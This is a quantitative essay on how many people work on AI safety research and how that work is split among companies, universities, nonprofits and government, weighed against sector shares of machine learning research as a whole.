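Suppose the field has 90,000 people, C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. (These values are illustrations, not Leech's.) Then SR is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.0065, which gives 585 safety researchers, 405 from capabilities work and 180 from short-term safety work. Leech then applied an 80% discount, assuming that this indirect work achieves a fifth as much per unit as work aimed at AGI. In this example, that reduces the 585 to 117. He set the discount high because he wanted a lower bound.

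The estimate of 585 is in full-time equivalents, so the headcount could be in the thousands if many academics each do a little of the work. The estimate of 117 is even further from a headcount because it measures how useful the work is. The undiscounted figure of 585 is therefore the better guide to how many people do safety research.

Both figures are proportional to SL, because SL appears in both terms:

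| SL | Full-time researchers | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 12 |
| 5% | 293 | 59 |
| 10% | 585 | 117 |
| 20% | 1,170 | 234 |
| 50% | 2,925 | 585 |

The size of the field has comparatively little effect, since increasing it from 84,000 to 103,000 academics only raises the estimate from 546 to 670. Nobody has measured SL, and Leech conceded that if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems, the relevant share would be close to zero. A commenter who was deploying AI models in hospitals thought that at least 90% of research on explaining models' decisions had no relevance to existential safety, which would make SL at most 10% for that large topic. The closeness of 585 to Hilton's 580 is not evidence for either estimate, because equally plausible values of SL give anything from 59 to almost 3,000.

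### The argument over indirect work

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about how much each group contributed. But he thought it more likely that the discount should be larger, because AI alignment probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems. He guessed that dedicated safety researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

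Leech cites a review of the 2019 safety literature that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism movement. If these are the dedicated researchers and the 585 above are the rest, an 80% discount gives the dedicated group 48% of the value-weighted work. The discount would have to be about 92% to give them 70%.

Leech agreed that weighting by value was clearly better, and said he had used headcount because it was easier. He asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment that could supply the weights. He also suggested that some of the disagreement was about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment. He had assumed they transfer fairly well.

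Shlegeris also noted that Leech's examples seemed to undermine his own case. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning (inferring someone's goals from their behaviour), and named two pieces of EA safety work from 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech replied that these were just the contributions he had come across, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more.

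Another commenter asked how much less useful research is when the researcher has never heard of existential risk. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. Those losses would reduce the 585 to 527 and 12, respectively.

These objections are mainly about the value of the research, so they have less force against using the model to count people, since a researcher whose alignment work achieves nothing is still a researcher. But SL is a judgement of relevance, so the count still depends partly on this dispute. In a later review of his own post, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which seems fair. The model makes it hard to believe that academia outside the listed groups contributes nothing, but it is too imprecise to show whether 100 or 1,000 people there contribute.

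Adding its result to McAleese's 604 would count some of the academics Leech had in mind twice. McAleese's total has included the Stanford Center for AI Safety since 2025, and Leech used that center as an example of academic safety work that never mentioned AGI.

### Shares of safety papers by sector

Papers usually state where their authors work, so one can count them by sector. An early attempt, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covered only safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), looked through the companies' websites. They also searched arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post their papers, for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies.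 They found 80 papers, of which 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 about interpretability. None was about controlling models that might be misaligned. IAPS didn't count papers from anywhere else, so the total doesn't show the companies' share of the field.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025. They found most of them by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" and "foundation model". They classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as research on safety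 and reliability.

The universities had 795 of these papers and the companies had 383 (33%). Strauss and colleagues also divided each paper among its authors, so an institution with two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half of it. This gives the universities 438 papers and the companies 255, raising the companies' share to 37%. The total falls from 1,178 to 693 because many co-authors work at other institutions.

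The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University covers far more of the literature. Its first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, still about 2%. ETO's current figures, in *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

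ETO does not give the share of these articles that came from companies, but it lists the ten companies with the most. Google has 363, Microsoft 326, IBM 241, Amazon 194, Tencent 162, Alibaba 125, Meta 124, Robert Bosch 93, Nvidia 83 and Baidu 76. These counts add up to 1,787, or 3% of the total, but include duplicates if some of the companies published together. ETO's figures do not show how many articles companies outside the top ten would add.

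The newest count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. A full-text search of about 2,300 of the safety papers found authors from Google DeepMind on 107, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51, so the three companies together contributed to at most about 10% of them.

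| Count | Period | Safety papers | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues, whole papers | 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 33% (five companies) |
| Strauss and colleagues, divided among authors | 2020 to March 2025 | 693 | 37% (five companies) |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | At most 3% (ten companies) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | About 2,300 | At most 10% (three companies) |

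The shares differ so much mainly because Strauss and colleagues included only six universities. Four of these (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) have 1,955 articles in ETO's list of leading organisations, and Google, Microsoft and Meta have 813. The companies' share among these seven institutions is 29%, close to the 33% that Strauss and colleagues found. But the four universities have only about 3.5% of ETO's total. Most of the literature comes from institutions that Strauss and colleagues did not cover, and most of those are probably universities.

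The 33% and 37% therefore cover only a few leading institutions and don't measure the companies' share of all safety research. The conference figure of 10% is the best available estimate for the three frontier companies, but it excludes all other companies, including Meta and Microsoft. It also counts a paper as DeepMind's if at least one author works there.

None of these counts gives a share for nonprofits or government. The closest is the conference post's list of the organisations that led the most papers. MATS is first with 48, about 2% of the total. But the post credits a paper to a fellowship programme even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements, so some of these papers would count as university papers by the authors' stated affiliations.

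### Robustness, fairness and other neighbouring subjects

A keyword search for safety papers can easily include work that few safety researchers would consider part of their field. Strauss and colleagues first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained one of about two dozen words, including "control", "testing", "trust", "privacy" and "fairness". About half of the generative AI papers passed. The team then used a language model to check those papers, which removed about two-thirds of them.

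ETO's deliberately broad definition, given in *How we define AI safety*, covers any research focused on making AI systems do what they should in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability, bias and the training of users. Research on self-driving cars seems to qualify, which may explain why Bosch, a maker of car parts, has 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten companies listed, so each has at most 76. By McAleese's definition, Anthropic has the largest safety staff of any company.

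ETO trained its classifier on 2,806 articles that its staff labelled by hand. ETO's *Documentation* reports a precision of 73.1%, meaning that about 27% of the articles the classifier selects are not about safety, and a recall of 79.8%, meaning that it misses about 20% of those that are. If these rates hold for the whole literature, the two errors nearly cancel, and correcting for them lowers the total from 56,000 to about 51,000. Disagreement about the definition is a larger problem. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time.

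The conference post uses a narrower definition, putting fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories. But 298 of its 2,328 papers are about adversarial robustness, so its count would still include a PhD student who works on that topic and never mentions AI risk. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Control, which means limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do, has only 9.

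The choice of topics also affects the sector shares. Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models, while research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. The more ethics and bias research a count includes, the smaller the companies' share would be. Counting both subjects also combines two groups of researchers that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found to be largely separate, with few papers in between. The study analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

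### Papers with authors in two sectors

Suppose four authors at Berkeley and one at Google DeepMind write a safety paper, with a Berkeley student as first author. IAPS would leave it out unless DeepMind's website linked to it. ETO would count one article for Berkeley and one for Google. Strauss and colleagues would give Berkeley 0.8 of a paper and DeepMind 0.2. The conference post would count it among DeepMind's 107 papers, but not among the 42 that DeepMind led.

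The gap between 107 and 42 shows how much the rule matters. Someone outside DeepMind led most of the safety papers with a DeepMind author. The post suggests that this is because company researchers often mentor or write with people elsewhere. It also notes that its software named non-company organisations as the leader too often, so 42 may be too low.

Joint papers between academics and companies are less common in AI research as a whole. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that, in most months, the number of AI preprints with both academic and company authors was between 23% and 37% of what would be expected if authors teamed up at random. Strauss and colleagues likewise found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and universities they studied. If that holds for safety research generally, the choice of rule will affect the figures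 for individual companies more than the division between sectors.

Authors with two affiliations are also difficult to count. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to one institution, favoring the eleven leading institutions they were studying. A professor who works four days a week at a smaller university and part-time at Google would therefore count entirely as a Google author. This rule can only increase the leading institutions' share of authors.

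Some papers give no usable affiliation. ETO includes them in its total but may leave them out of its figures for countries and organisations. *Structural shifts* instead assigns such papers to sectors at random, in proportions taken from a hand-checked sample. This is better if the unknown papers resemble the sample.

Changes in ETO's figures show how unreliable affiliation data can be. In its 2025 analysis, 30% of 45,000 articles had American authors, which is about 13,500. The next edition dropped 2018 and added 2024. American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, so the number should have risen, but it fell to 11,829. Google was one of the three most prolific organisations in the earlier edition and is seventh in the new one. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) mentions more accurate affiliation data, which probably accounts for much of the change. The company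 figures from the earlier editions are best ignored.

### Research that never becomes a paper

Company researchers have reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that the same research can make a model safer and more capable, so publishing it may help a competitor. Details of a safeguard might also help people get around it. Some researchers just don't want to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. McAleese's estimate of DeepMind's safety staff rose between 2022 and 2025, so fewer papers may not mean fewer researchers.

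Even published work is easy to miss. The first version of the mapping by IAPS had 61 papers because a coding error had wrongly excluded some. Correcting it raised the total by 31%. Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024) shared the corrected version on LessWrong, where Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, commented that it missed about half of DeepMind's output in his area. He listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a generous definition, and two series of blog posts. Oscar Delaney explained that the papers had none of the search terms in their titles and that DeepMind's website did not link to them. He did not add them because he had no similar corrections for the other companies.

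The counts are also inconsistent about which blog posts and online articles they include. IAPS counted Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic's website called them papers, but did not count comparable posts from DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues included research posts only from Anthropic and OpenAI. An AI-generated collection, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, at first included nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its interpretability articles, because it relied mainly on arXiv.

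A collection of papers can miss university research, just as a list of organisations can, if the search starts from well-known organisations. A reader of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of safety papers, noticed that it included one 2019 paper on robustness by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues but not another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference was that the included paper had co-authors from DeepMind.

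### From papers to people

The conference post offers a way to check how much the organisation lists miss. It compared the safety papers with a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were connected to one of these. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, or 16%. The search probably missed about a tenth of the connections, and correcting for this raises the share to 17%. At least four-fifths of recent safety papers at these conferences therefore came from people with no visible tie to the organised field. This is evidence that many academics work on safety unnoticed, and it is much firmer than Leech's model. It also supports the CHAI researcher who criticised McAleese's table for leaving them out.

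Dividing McAleese's 604 by 16% gives about 3,800 researchers, which is probably far too many. People at safety organisations publish much of their work as blog posts and reports, which the conference count leaves out, so 16% understates their share of the research. Many of the other authors may also have written one safety paper and spent the rest of the year on other work.

Estimating the number of researchers from the number of papers requires the average number of authors per paper and of papers per author. If a year's conferences accept 1,000 safety papers (there were 999 in 2026, before NeurIPS), each paper has five authors, and the average author is on 1.5 of them, then about 3,300 people wrote them (1,000 × 5 / 1.5). The figures of five authors and 1.5 papers are invented. If these people spend a fifth of their time on safety, they amount to about 670 FTEs, and if they spend half,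 about 1,700.

The IAPS count provides a rough check. The three companies published 80 papers in 31 months, or about 31 a year, and McAleese estimated their safety staff at about 55 during that time. This works out to about 1.8 researchers per annual paper. At the same rate, 999 papers would represent about 1,800 full-time researchers. If IAPS missed half of the companies' papers, as Conmy found for one team, the estimate drops to about 900. It would be lower still if academics write more papers per person than company staff, which may well be true because their careers depend on publications.

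## Where machine learning research as a whole is done

If a third of safety researchers work at companies, that could be a high or a low share, depending on how much of machine learning research companies do in general. No single figure measures this. Universities write most of the world's AI papers, companies build almost all the leading models, and most new PhDs in AI take jobs at companies. The newest figures are:

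| Measure | Year and coverage | Companies | Universities | Government | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs of new AI PhDs | 2024, US and Canada | 63% | 32% | 2% | Not separate |
| First jobs of all new computing PhDs | 2025, US | 62% | 32% | 3% | Not separate |
| All AI papers | 2024, world | 11% | 68% | 12% | 5% |
| All AI papers | 2024, US | 24% | 51% | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Papers at ten leading conferences | 2020 | 38% (at least one company author) | – | – | – |
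| The 100 most-cited AI papers | 2024 | 6% (companies alone) | Largest share | – | – |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 92% | 1%, plus 5% joint with companies | 2% with nonprofits | 2% with government |

Most of these figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The conference figure is older and comes from Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies were coming to dominate AI research. The same findings appear in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*.

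### Where new PhDs take jobs

The best data on PhD destinations cover only North America. For the *Taulbee Survey 2025* and its predecessors, the Computing Research Association asked PhD-granting computing departments in the US and Canada what their graduates did next. Ahmed and colleagues used these data to show that companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. In the life sciences, according to Brookings, companies hired roughly 30% to 40% of new PhDs over the same period.

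The share of new AI PhDs who go to companies has fallen since. Stanford HAI puts it at 77% in 2022 and 65% in 2024, counting only people who went to a company, a university or the government. In 2024, 288 went to companies, 145 to universities and 9 to government. The table's figure is 63% because it also includes about 17 people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some "other" situation. The 65% is the one to compare with Ahmed and colleagues' figure for 2020, because the counts for that year (153 of 219) give 70% when calculated the same way.

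Companies hired 280 of these graduates in 2022, 278 in 2023 and 288 in 2024. The company share fell because the number who took university jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI writes that the academic share nearly doubled after 2022, but by its own counts the number nearly doubled, while the share rose from 22% to 33%. It sees the increase as a challenge to the idea that universities are suffering a "brain drain" of AI experts.

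That may be too optimistic, because newer data for computing as a whole suggest that the shift was partly temporary. In 63 departments that reported every year, the Computing Research Association found that the share of new PhDs with known jobs who went to companies fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. The academic share fell from 40% to 33% between 2024 and 2025. AI graduates are only part of this group and may have followed a different path, but a two-year change in a small field is weak evidence of a trend.

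The data on nonprofits is poor because nonprofit research organisations have no category of their own. A department might report a job at one as "other" or put it under one of the three main sectors. If departments always chose "other", nonprofits would have taken at most about 4% of the AI PhDs in 2024. Government hired 2%, up from a low of 0.7% in 2021, an increase from two people to nine.

In the 2025 survey, departments also could not give a type of employment for 578 of the 2,093 computing PhDs awarded in the US. Of the remaining graduates, 62% joined companies. The share of all graduates joining companies would be 72% if all 578 had done so and 45% if none had. The true share is probably not near either extreme, but departments may well keep better track of graduates who stay in academia, which would make the reported company share too low. Some departments don't answer the survey at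 all, and the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives an average response rate of 73% for American institutions.

The Taulbee survey's larger omission is the rest of the world, including all European graduates. Britain, Germany and France together awarded 3,052 doctorates in information and communication technology in 2023, compared with 2,874 in the United States, according to OECD figures reported by Stanford HAI. The OECD figures themselves exclude China and India. The Taulbee survey also covers only computing departments, so it misses people who work on machine learning in departments of statistics, physics or electrical engineering.

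### Where working researchers are employed

The share of new PhD graduates whose first job is at a company can be quite different from the share of all researchers who work at companies. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 people start a PhD each year, spend five years on it, and then work for thirty. If 63 of each year's graduates join companies, 32 stay in universities and 5 go elsewhere, the field will eventually have 500 students and 3,000 graduates, of whom 1,890 are at companies. Companies then employ 63% of the graduates but only 54% of all researchers, because the students are at universities. In a field that is growing quickly, students are a larger part of the total, so the company share is even lower.

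Academics who move to companies in mid-career also raise the company share. Brookings reports that such moves by AI faculty have increased eightfold since 2006, much faster than the number of computer science faculty has grown. Companies further add to their share by hiring many people without a PhD, who don't appear in data on PhD destinations.

There appears to be no good count of the world's AI researchers by employer. The closest is a dataset from the firm Zeki, which looks for people who have produced AI research, datasets or models. Stanford HAI publishes figures from this dataset for 21 countries, which together had about 523,000 "authors and inventors" in 2025, including about 221,000 in the United States, 50,000 in India and 49,000 in Germany. The published breakdowns are by country, education, gender, specialisation and migration, not by employer.

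This dataset also leaves out China, which published 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024, more than the whole of Europe. Zeki counts anyone with a visible AI output, many of whom would not call themselves researchers. Only 42% of the people it lists in the United States have a PhD, so a survey of new PhDs would miss many AI workers.

Leech's figure for academics who work on AI and Zeki's total are five years apart and count different kinds of people. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives only a very unreliable estimate, 16% to 20%, of the share of AI researchers who work in universities.

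North America has better data for universities alone. Stanford HAI gives 6,683 faculty in computing and information departments in 2024–25, nearly two thirds of them on the tenure track. The Computing Research Association found 19,052 doctoral students in the departments that answered its latest survey, almost three for each faculty member. Both figures cover all of computing, the number of AI researchers in each is unknown, and nobody publishes a matching count for companies. But the ratio suggests that the university share of any headcount will depend heavily on whether the headcount includes doctoral students.

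### All AI papers

Papers are much easier to count than people. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 English-language AI papers from 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. It took the papers from OpenAlex and used software to classify computer science papers by topic from their titles and abstracts. Universities produced 68.1% of these papers, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5%, nonprofits 4.6% and other organisations 3.3%.

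Of the worldwide measures, this one gives the fullest breakdown by sector. It also includes a great deal of work unrelated to the models people usually mean by "AI". Only 23.8% of the papers appeared at conferences, where machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work. A hospital's study of image recognition in a medical journal counts as much as a paper introducing a new way to train language models.

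The sector shares exclude papers whose authors have no known affiliation, and there may be very many of these. Stanford HAI could not find a country for 39% of the 2024 papers. It thinks this share jumped probably because of changes in OpenAlex's records. Country and sector both depend on the author's institution, so the same papers may also lack a sector. If so, the sector shares describe only about 157,000 of the 258,000 papers. It would be unwise to read much into a change of a few percentage points from one year to the next, or to combine these figures with those from editions before 2025, which used a different database.

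The shares also vary a lot by country. In the United States, universities wrote 51% of AI papers, companies 24%, and government and nonprofits 12% to 13% each. In China, companies wrote 18%, government institutions 25%, and nonprofits only 2%. The government share is probably higher in China because bodies such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences belong to the state.

Companies write 24% of papers in the United States and 18% in China but only 11.5% worldwide. Weighting each country by its share of papers with a known location implies that companies write about 6% of papers in the rest of the world, though this estimate is rough because a paper with authors in two countries counts once for each. So the worldwide figure is a poor baseline for a group of researchers who mostly live in the United States. The choice of baseline matters even more for nonprofits, whose share of papers in the United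 States is more than twice their worldwide share.

### Papers at leading conferences

Companies are more prominent at the leading machine learning conferences. Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one company author at ten of these conferences rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) reports that their dataset contains 115,234 papers by 220,232 authors.

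Companies' share of this research has probably fallen since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined empirical papers from five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has dropped notably since, though it was still higher at the end of the period than at the start. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of papers written jointly by companies and universities was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then declined.

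The share of papers with a company author peaked slightly later in natural language processing, which deals with text and speech. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) puts it at 36% in the peak year, 2022, and 28% over the whole period. The three studies use different conferences, so their figures don't form one series. But all of them show a decline after the early 2020s, so the 38% from 2020 is probably too high for today.

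Companies' falling share of papers could mean that they publish less or that universities publish more. Either could happen without companies cutting their research staff. Companies have become more secretive about their models. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The total number of papers has also grown fast.

The share of papers credited to companies depends on whether joint work counts. Of the 58,687 language papers in *Conflicts of Interest*, 16,226 (27.7%) had at least one company author, but only 1,574 (2.7%) came from companies alone. About 90% of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry.

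Longer author lists can raise the figure too, even if companies employ no more of the authors. Suppose each author of a paper has a 10% chance of working at a company, whoever the co-authors are. The chance that a paper with *n* authors has at least one from a company is then

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 19% for two authors and 47% for six. Academics and company staff write together less often than this example assumes, as *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* found, so the real effect is weaker, but some of the rise from 22% to 38% may come from bigger teams. Dividing each paper among its authors would avoid the problem, and Ahmed and colleagues' headline figure does not do this.

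The choice of conference matters at least as much. At EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing, more than a third of papers had a company author, and the share was much lower at workshops. The field's North American conference had a much higher share than its European and Asian ones. At the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found a company author on 74 of 1,032 papers, or 7.2%. The share there rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 7.6% in 2025. The company with the most papers was a bank, Itaú Unibanco.

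Even lists of the leading companies depend on which papers are selected. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration* counts 612 papers from Microsoft Research Asia and 57 from Google. Google is among the most prolific AI companies by most other measures, so its low count probably reflects the choice of conferences, or how the software extracted company names from the papers, more than Google's actual output.

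None of these studies gives a separate share for nonprofits or government. *Conflicts of Interest* classifies papers as industry or academic, so it presumably counts researchers at nonprofit institutes as academics. A low company share at a conference therefore does not necessarily mean a high university share.

### Highly cited papers

Companies' papers tend to be cited more than universities' papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites research by Klinger and colleagues in which AI papers with a company involved received about twice as many citations as those without. A later study by Liang and colleagues, which *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity* summarises, also found that papers from company teams were more likely to be highly cited.

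Companies' share of the most-cited AI papers has fallen sharply. Stanford HAI sorts each year's 100 most-cited AI papers by sector. Companies had 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024, while universities had the most in every year.

The 6% figure understates companies' involvement because it excludes papers they wrote with universities, which are counted separately. Google alone had authors on seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, more than the six credited to all companies, so at least one of the seven must be joint work. Microsoft had authors on five. The 6% also isn't comparable to the 38% at leading conferences, which includes joint papers.

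The fall from 19 to 6 is better evidence of change because it uses the same definition throughout. It fits the decline at conferences, and companies can't collect citations for their most important methods if they keep them secret. But 100 papers is a small sample, and the list for a recent year keeps changing as citations accumulate. Moving a few papers from one category to another would noticeably change the counts.

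Citations also measure influence on other authors, which can differ from influence on products. A company might use a method in a model with millions of users without ever describing it in a paper. Thousands of students may also cite a survey article that contains no new research.

### Notable models

The strongest evidence that companies dominate machine learning research is their share of notable models. Epoch AI chooses models for its database by hand, for reasons such as a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or a high number of citations. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025 in that database. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%), universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. Other organisations built the remaining two, so nonprofits and government built about 2% at most, not counting any help they gave on the other models.

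The company share rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database, so the figures for a given year differ somewhat between editions. Three companies built 44% of the models in 2025: OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11).

Epoch AI assigns a model to a sector by its authors' employers. A model counts as a collaboration only if companies and universities each supply at least 30% of the authors, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*. A model by eight company researchers and two academics is therefore an industry model. In 2025, only one notable model worldwide counted as purely academic, although Tsinghua University helped to build four.

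The full list of categories, which also appears in Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), includes nonprofits and "research collectives" but not government. A state laboratory's model would have to go under another category. This has little effect on the company share, since so few models are left over, but it means the database can't be used to measure what governments do.

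Ahmed and colleagues used a narrower measure, the company share of each year's ten largest models by number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), averaged over three years. This share rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They argued that size is a fair guide to what a model can do. Repeating the analysis would be hard now because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their largest models. *Who is leading in AI?* similarly reports that companies carry out almost all of the training runs that use the most computing power.

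On a set of 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as translation or recognising objects, a company, alone or with a university, had the best model 26% of the time in 2013. By 2022 this had risen to 90%, according to Brookings.

Money explains much of the difference between models and papers. A university group can write a good paper about a model someone else trained, but training a leading model takes computing power that few universities can afford. In 2021, companies' models for one standard image recognition test were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. According to Brookings, Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, while American federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021.

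For the same reason, a sector's share of notable models is a poor guide to how many researchers work in it. A model built by hundreds of engineers counts the same as one built by a team of five. Universities could employ most of the world's AI researchers and still produce only one notable model a year if they couldn't afford to train more.

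## Sector shares of safety research compared with machine learning

McAleese did not divide his totals by sector, but he published a figure for each group. The table below sorts the groups into sectors for the 2022 count in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* and for the corrected rows of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, leaving out the three groups that had closed or stopped technical work.

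| Sector | FTEs in 2022 | Share | FTEs in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 55 | 20% | 90 | 15% |
| Other companies | 26 | 9% | 73 | 12% |
| Universities | 68 | 25% | 136 | 23% |
| Nonprofits and independents | 48 | 17% | 254 | 42% |
| Government | 0 | 0% | 51 | 8% |
| Unassigned ("Other" row) | 80 | 29% | – | – |
| Total | 277 | 100% | 604 | 100% |

The 2025 figures come from sorting the 66 active groups as follows, with FTEs in brackets:

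- **Frontier companies:** Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15), Meta (5).
- **Other companies:** Goodfire (29), Conjecture (10), Realm Labs (6), GoodAI (5), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4), Gray Swan AI (3), Lakera (3), Softmax (3), Virtue AI (3), Aligned AI (2).
- **Universities:** the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), CHAI (10), MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group (10), Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (5), the Prague group (5), Roman Yampolskiy (1), and the groups of David Krueger (15), David Bau (12), Sharon Li (10), Yaodong Yang (10), Jacob Steinhardt (9), Vincent Conitzer (8), Dawn Song (5), Max Tegmark (5), He He (4), Scott Niekum (4) and Shi Feng (3).
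- **Nonprofits and independents:** METR (31), Apart Research (30), MATS (20), Apollo Research (19), Constellation (18), the Fund for Alignment Research (15), Transluce (15), LawZero (10), the London Initiative for AI Safety (10), Redwood Research (10), Timaeus (8), Palisade Research (6), and 20 smaller entries with 62 FTEs between them.
- **Government:** the UK's AI Security Institute (50) and ARIA, a British research funding agency (1).

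For 2022, the frontier companies are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other companies are GoodAI, Conjecture, Aligned AI and Encultured AI. The nonprofits are Redwood Research, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, the Fund for Alignment Research, Apart Research and the Alignment Research Center. The remaining named groups are at universities.

### Doubtful assignments

McAleese's tables don't give the legal form of each group, so some of these assignments are judgement calls. Most have little effect on the sector shares. For example, moving the Harvard student team and the Prague group out of the universities would lower the university share by less than two percentage points. Apollo Research is the largest group that could reasonably go under either nonprofits or companies. Counting it as a company would lower the nonprofit share from 42% to 39% and raise the combined company share from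 27% to 30%.

The duplicate row for Apart Research raises the nonprofit share by only about two percentage points. Nonprofits would have 274 of 624 FTEs, or 44%, with the two original rows, which total 50 FTEs. They have 42% with the single row of 30 FTEs, and would have 39% without Apart.

The five field-building organisations, which include Apart and MATS, raise a more serious doubt. All five are nonprofits, and it is unclear how many of their 83 FTEs do research. Excluding all 83 would reduce the nonprofits to 171 of 521 FTEs, or 33%, and raise the companies' combined share to 31%. That is too strict if some of them are fellows doing research, but it shows that the nonprofits' large lead depends partly on organisations that mainly help other people do research.

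The government share depends almost entirely on the estimate of 50 people at the AI Security Institute. McAleese counted another 60 people, at the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in his non-technical table. If all 60 were technical, government would have 17% of the total. The true figure is probably well below that, but even a few technical staff at each body would raise the government share.

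The main problem with the 2022 figures is the "Other" row, which combines independent researchers with trainees and students. Counting everyone in that row with the nonprofits and independents would give that sector 46% of the 2022 total, more than in 2025, while counting them all with the universities would put the university share at 53%. The nonprofits' apparent rise from 17% to 42% is therefore partly a result of how McAleese grouped people in his first table.

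### How easily the ranking changes

The 2025 figures also leave out company staff and academics whom McAleese could not easily find. Two rough tests show how much this could matter.

The first replaces his 90 FTEs at frontier companies with the 373 people Glass.ai found at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, as Olson reported in Mint. The second adds 500 academics to the university figure. The 500 is an assumption, because nobody has counted these academics. The other figures stay the same.

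| Version of the 2025 count | Total | Frontier companies | Other companies | Universities | Nonprofits | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's corrected table | 604 | 15% | 12% | 23% | 42% | 8% |
| With Glass.ai's 373 | 887 | 42% | 8% | 15% | 29% | 6% |
| With 500 more academics | 1,104 | 8% | 7% | 58% | 23% | 5% |
| With both changes | 1,387 | 27% | 5% | 46% | 18% | 4% |

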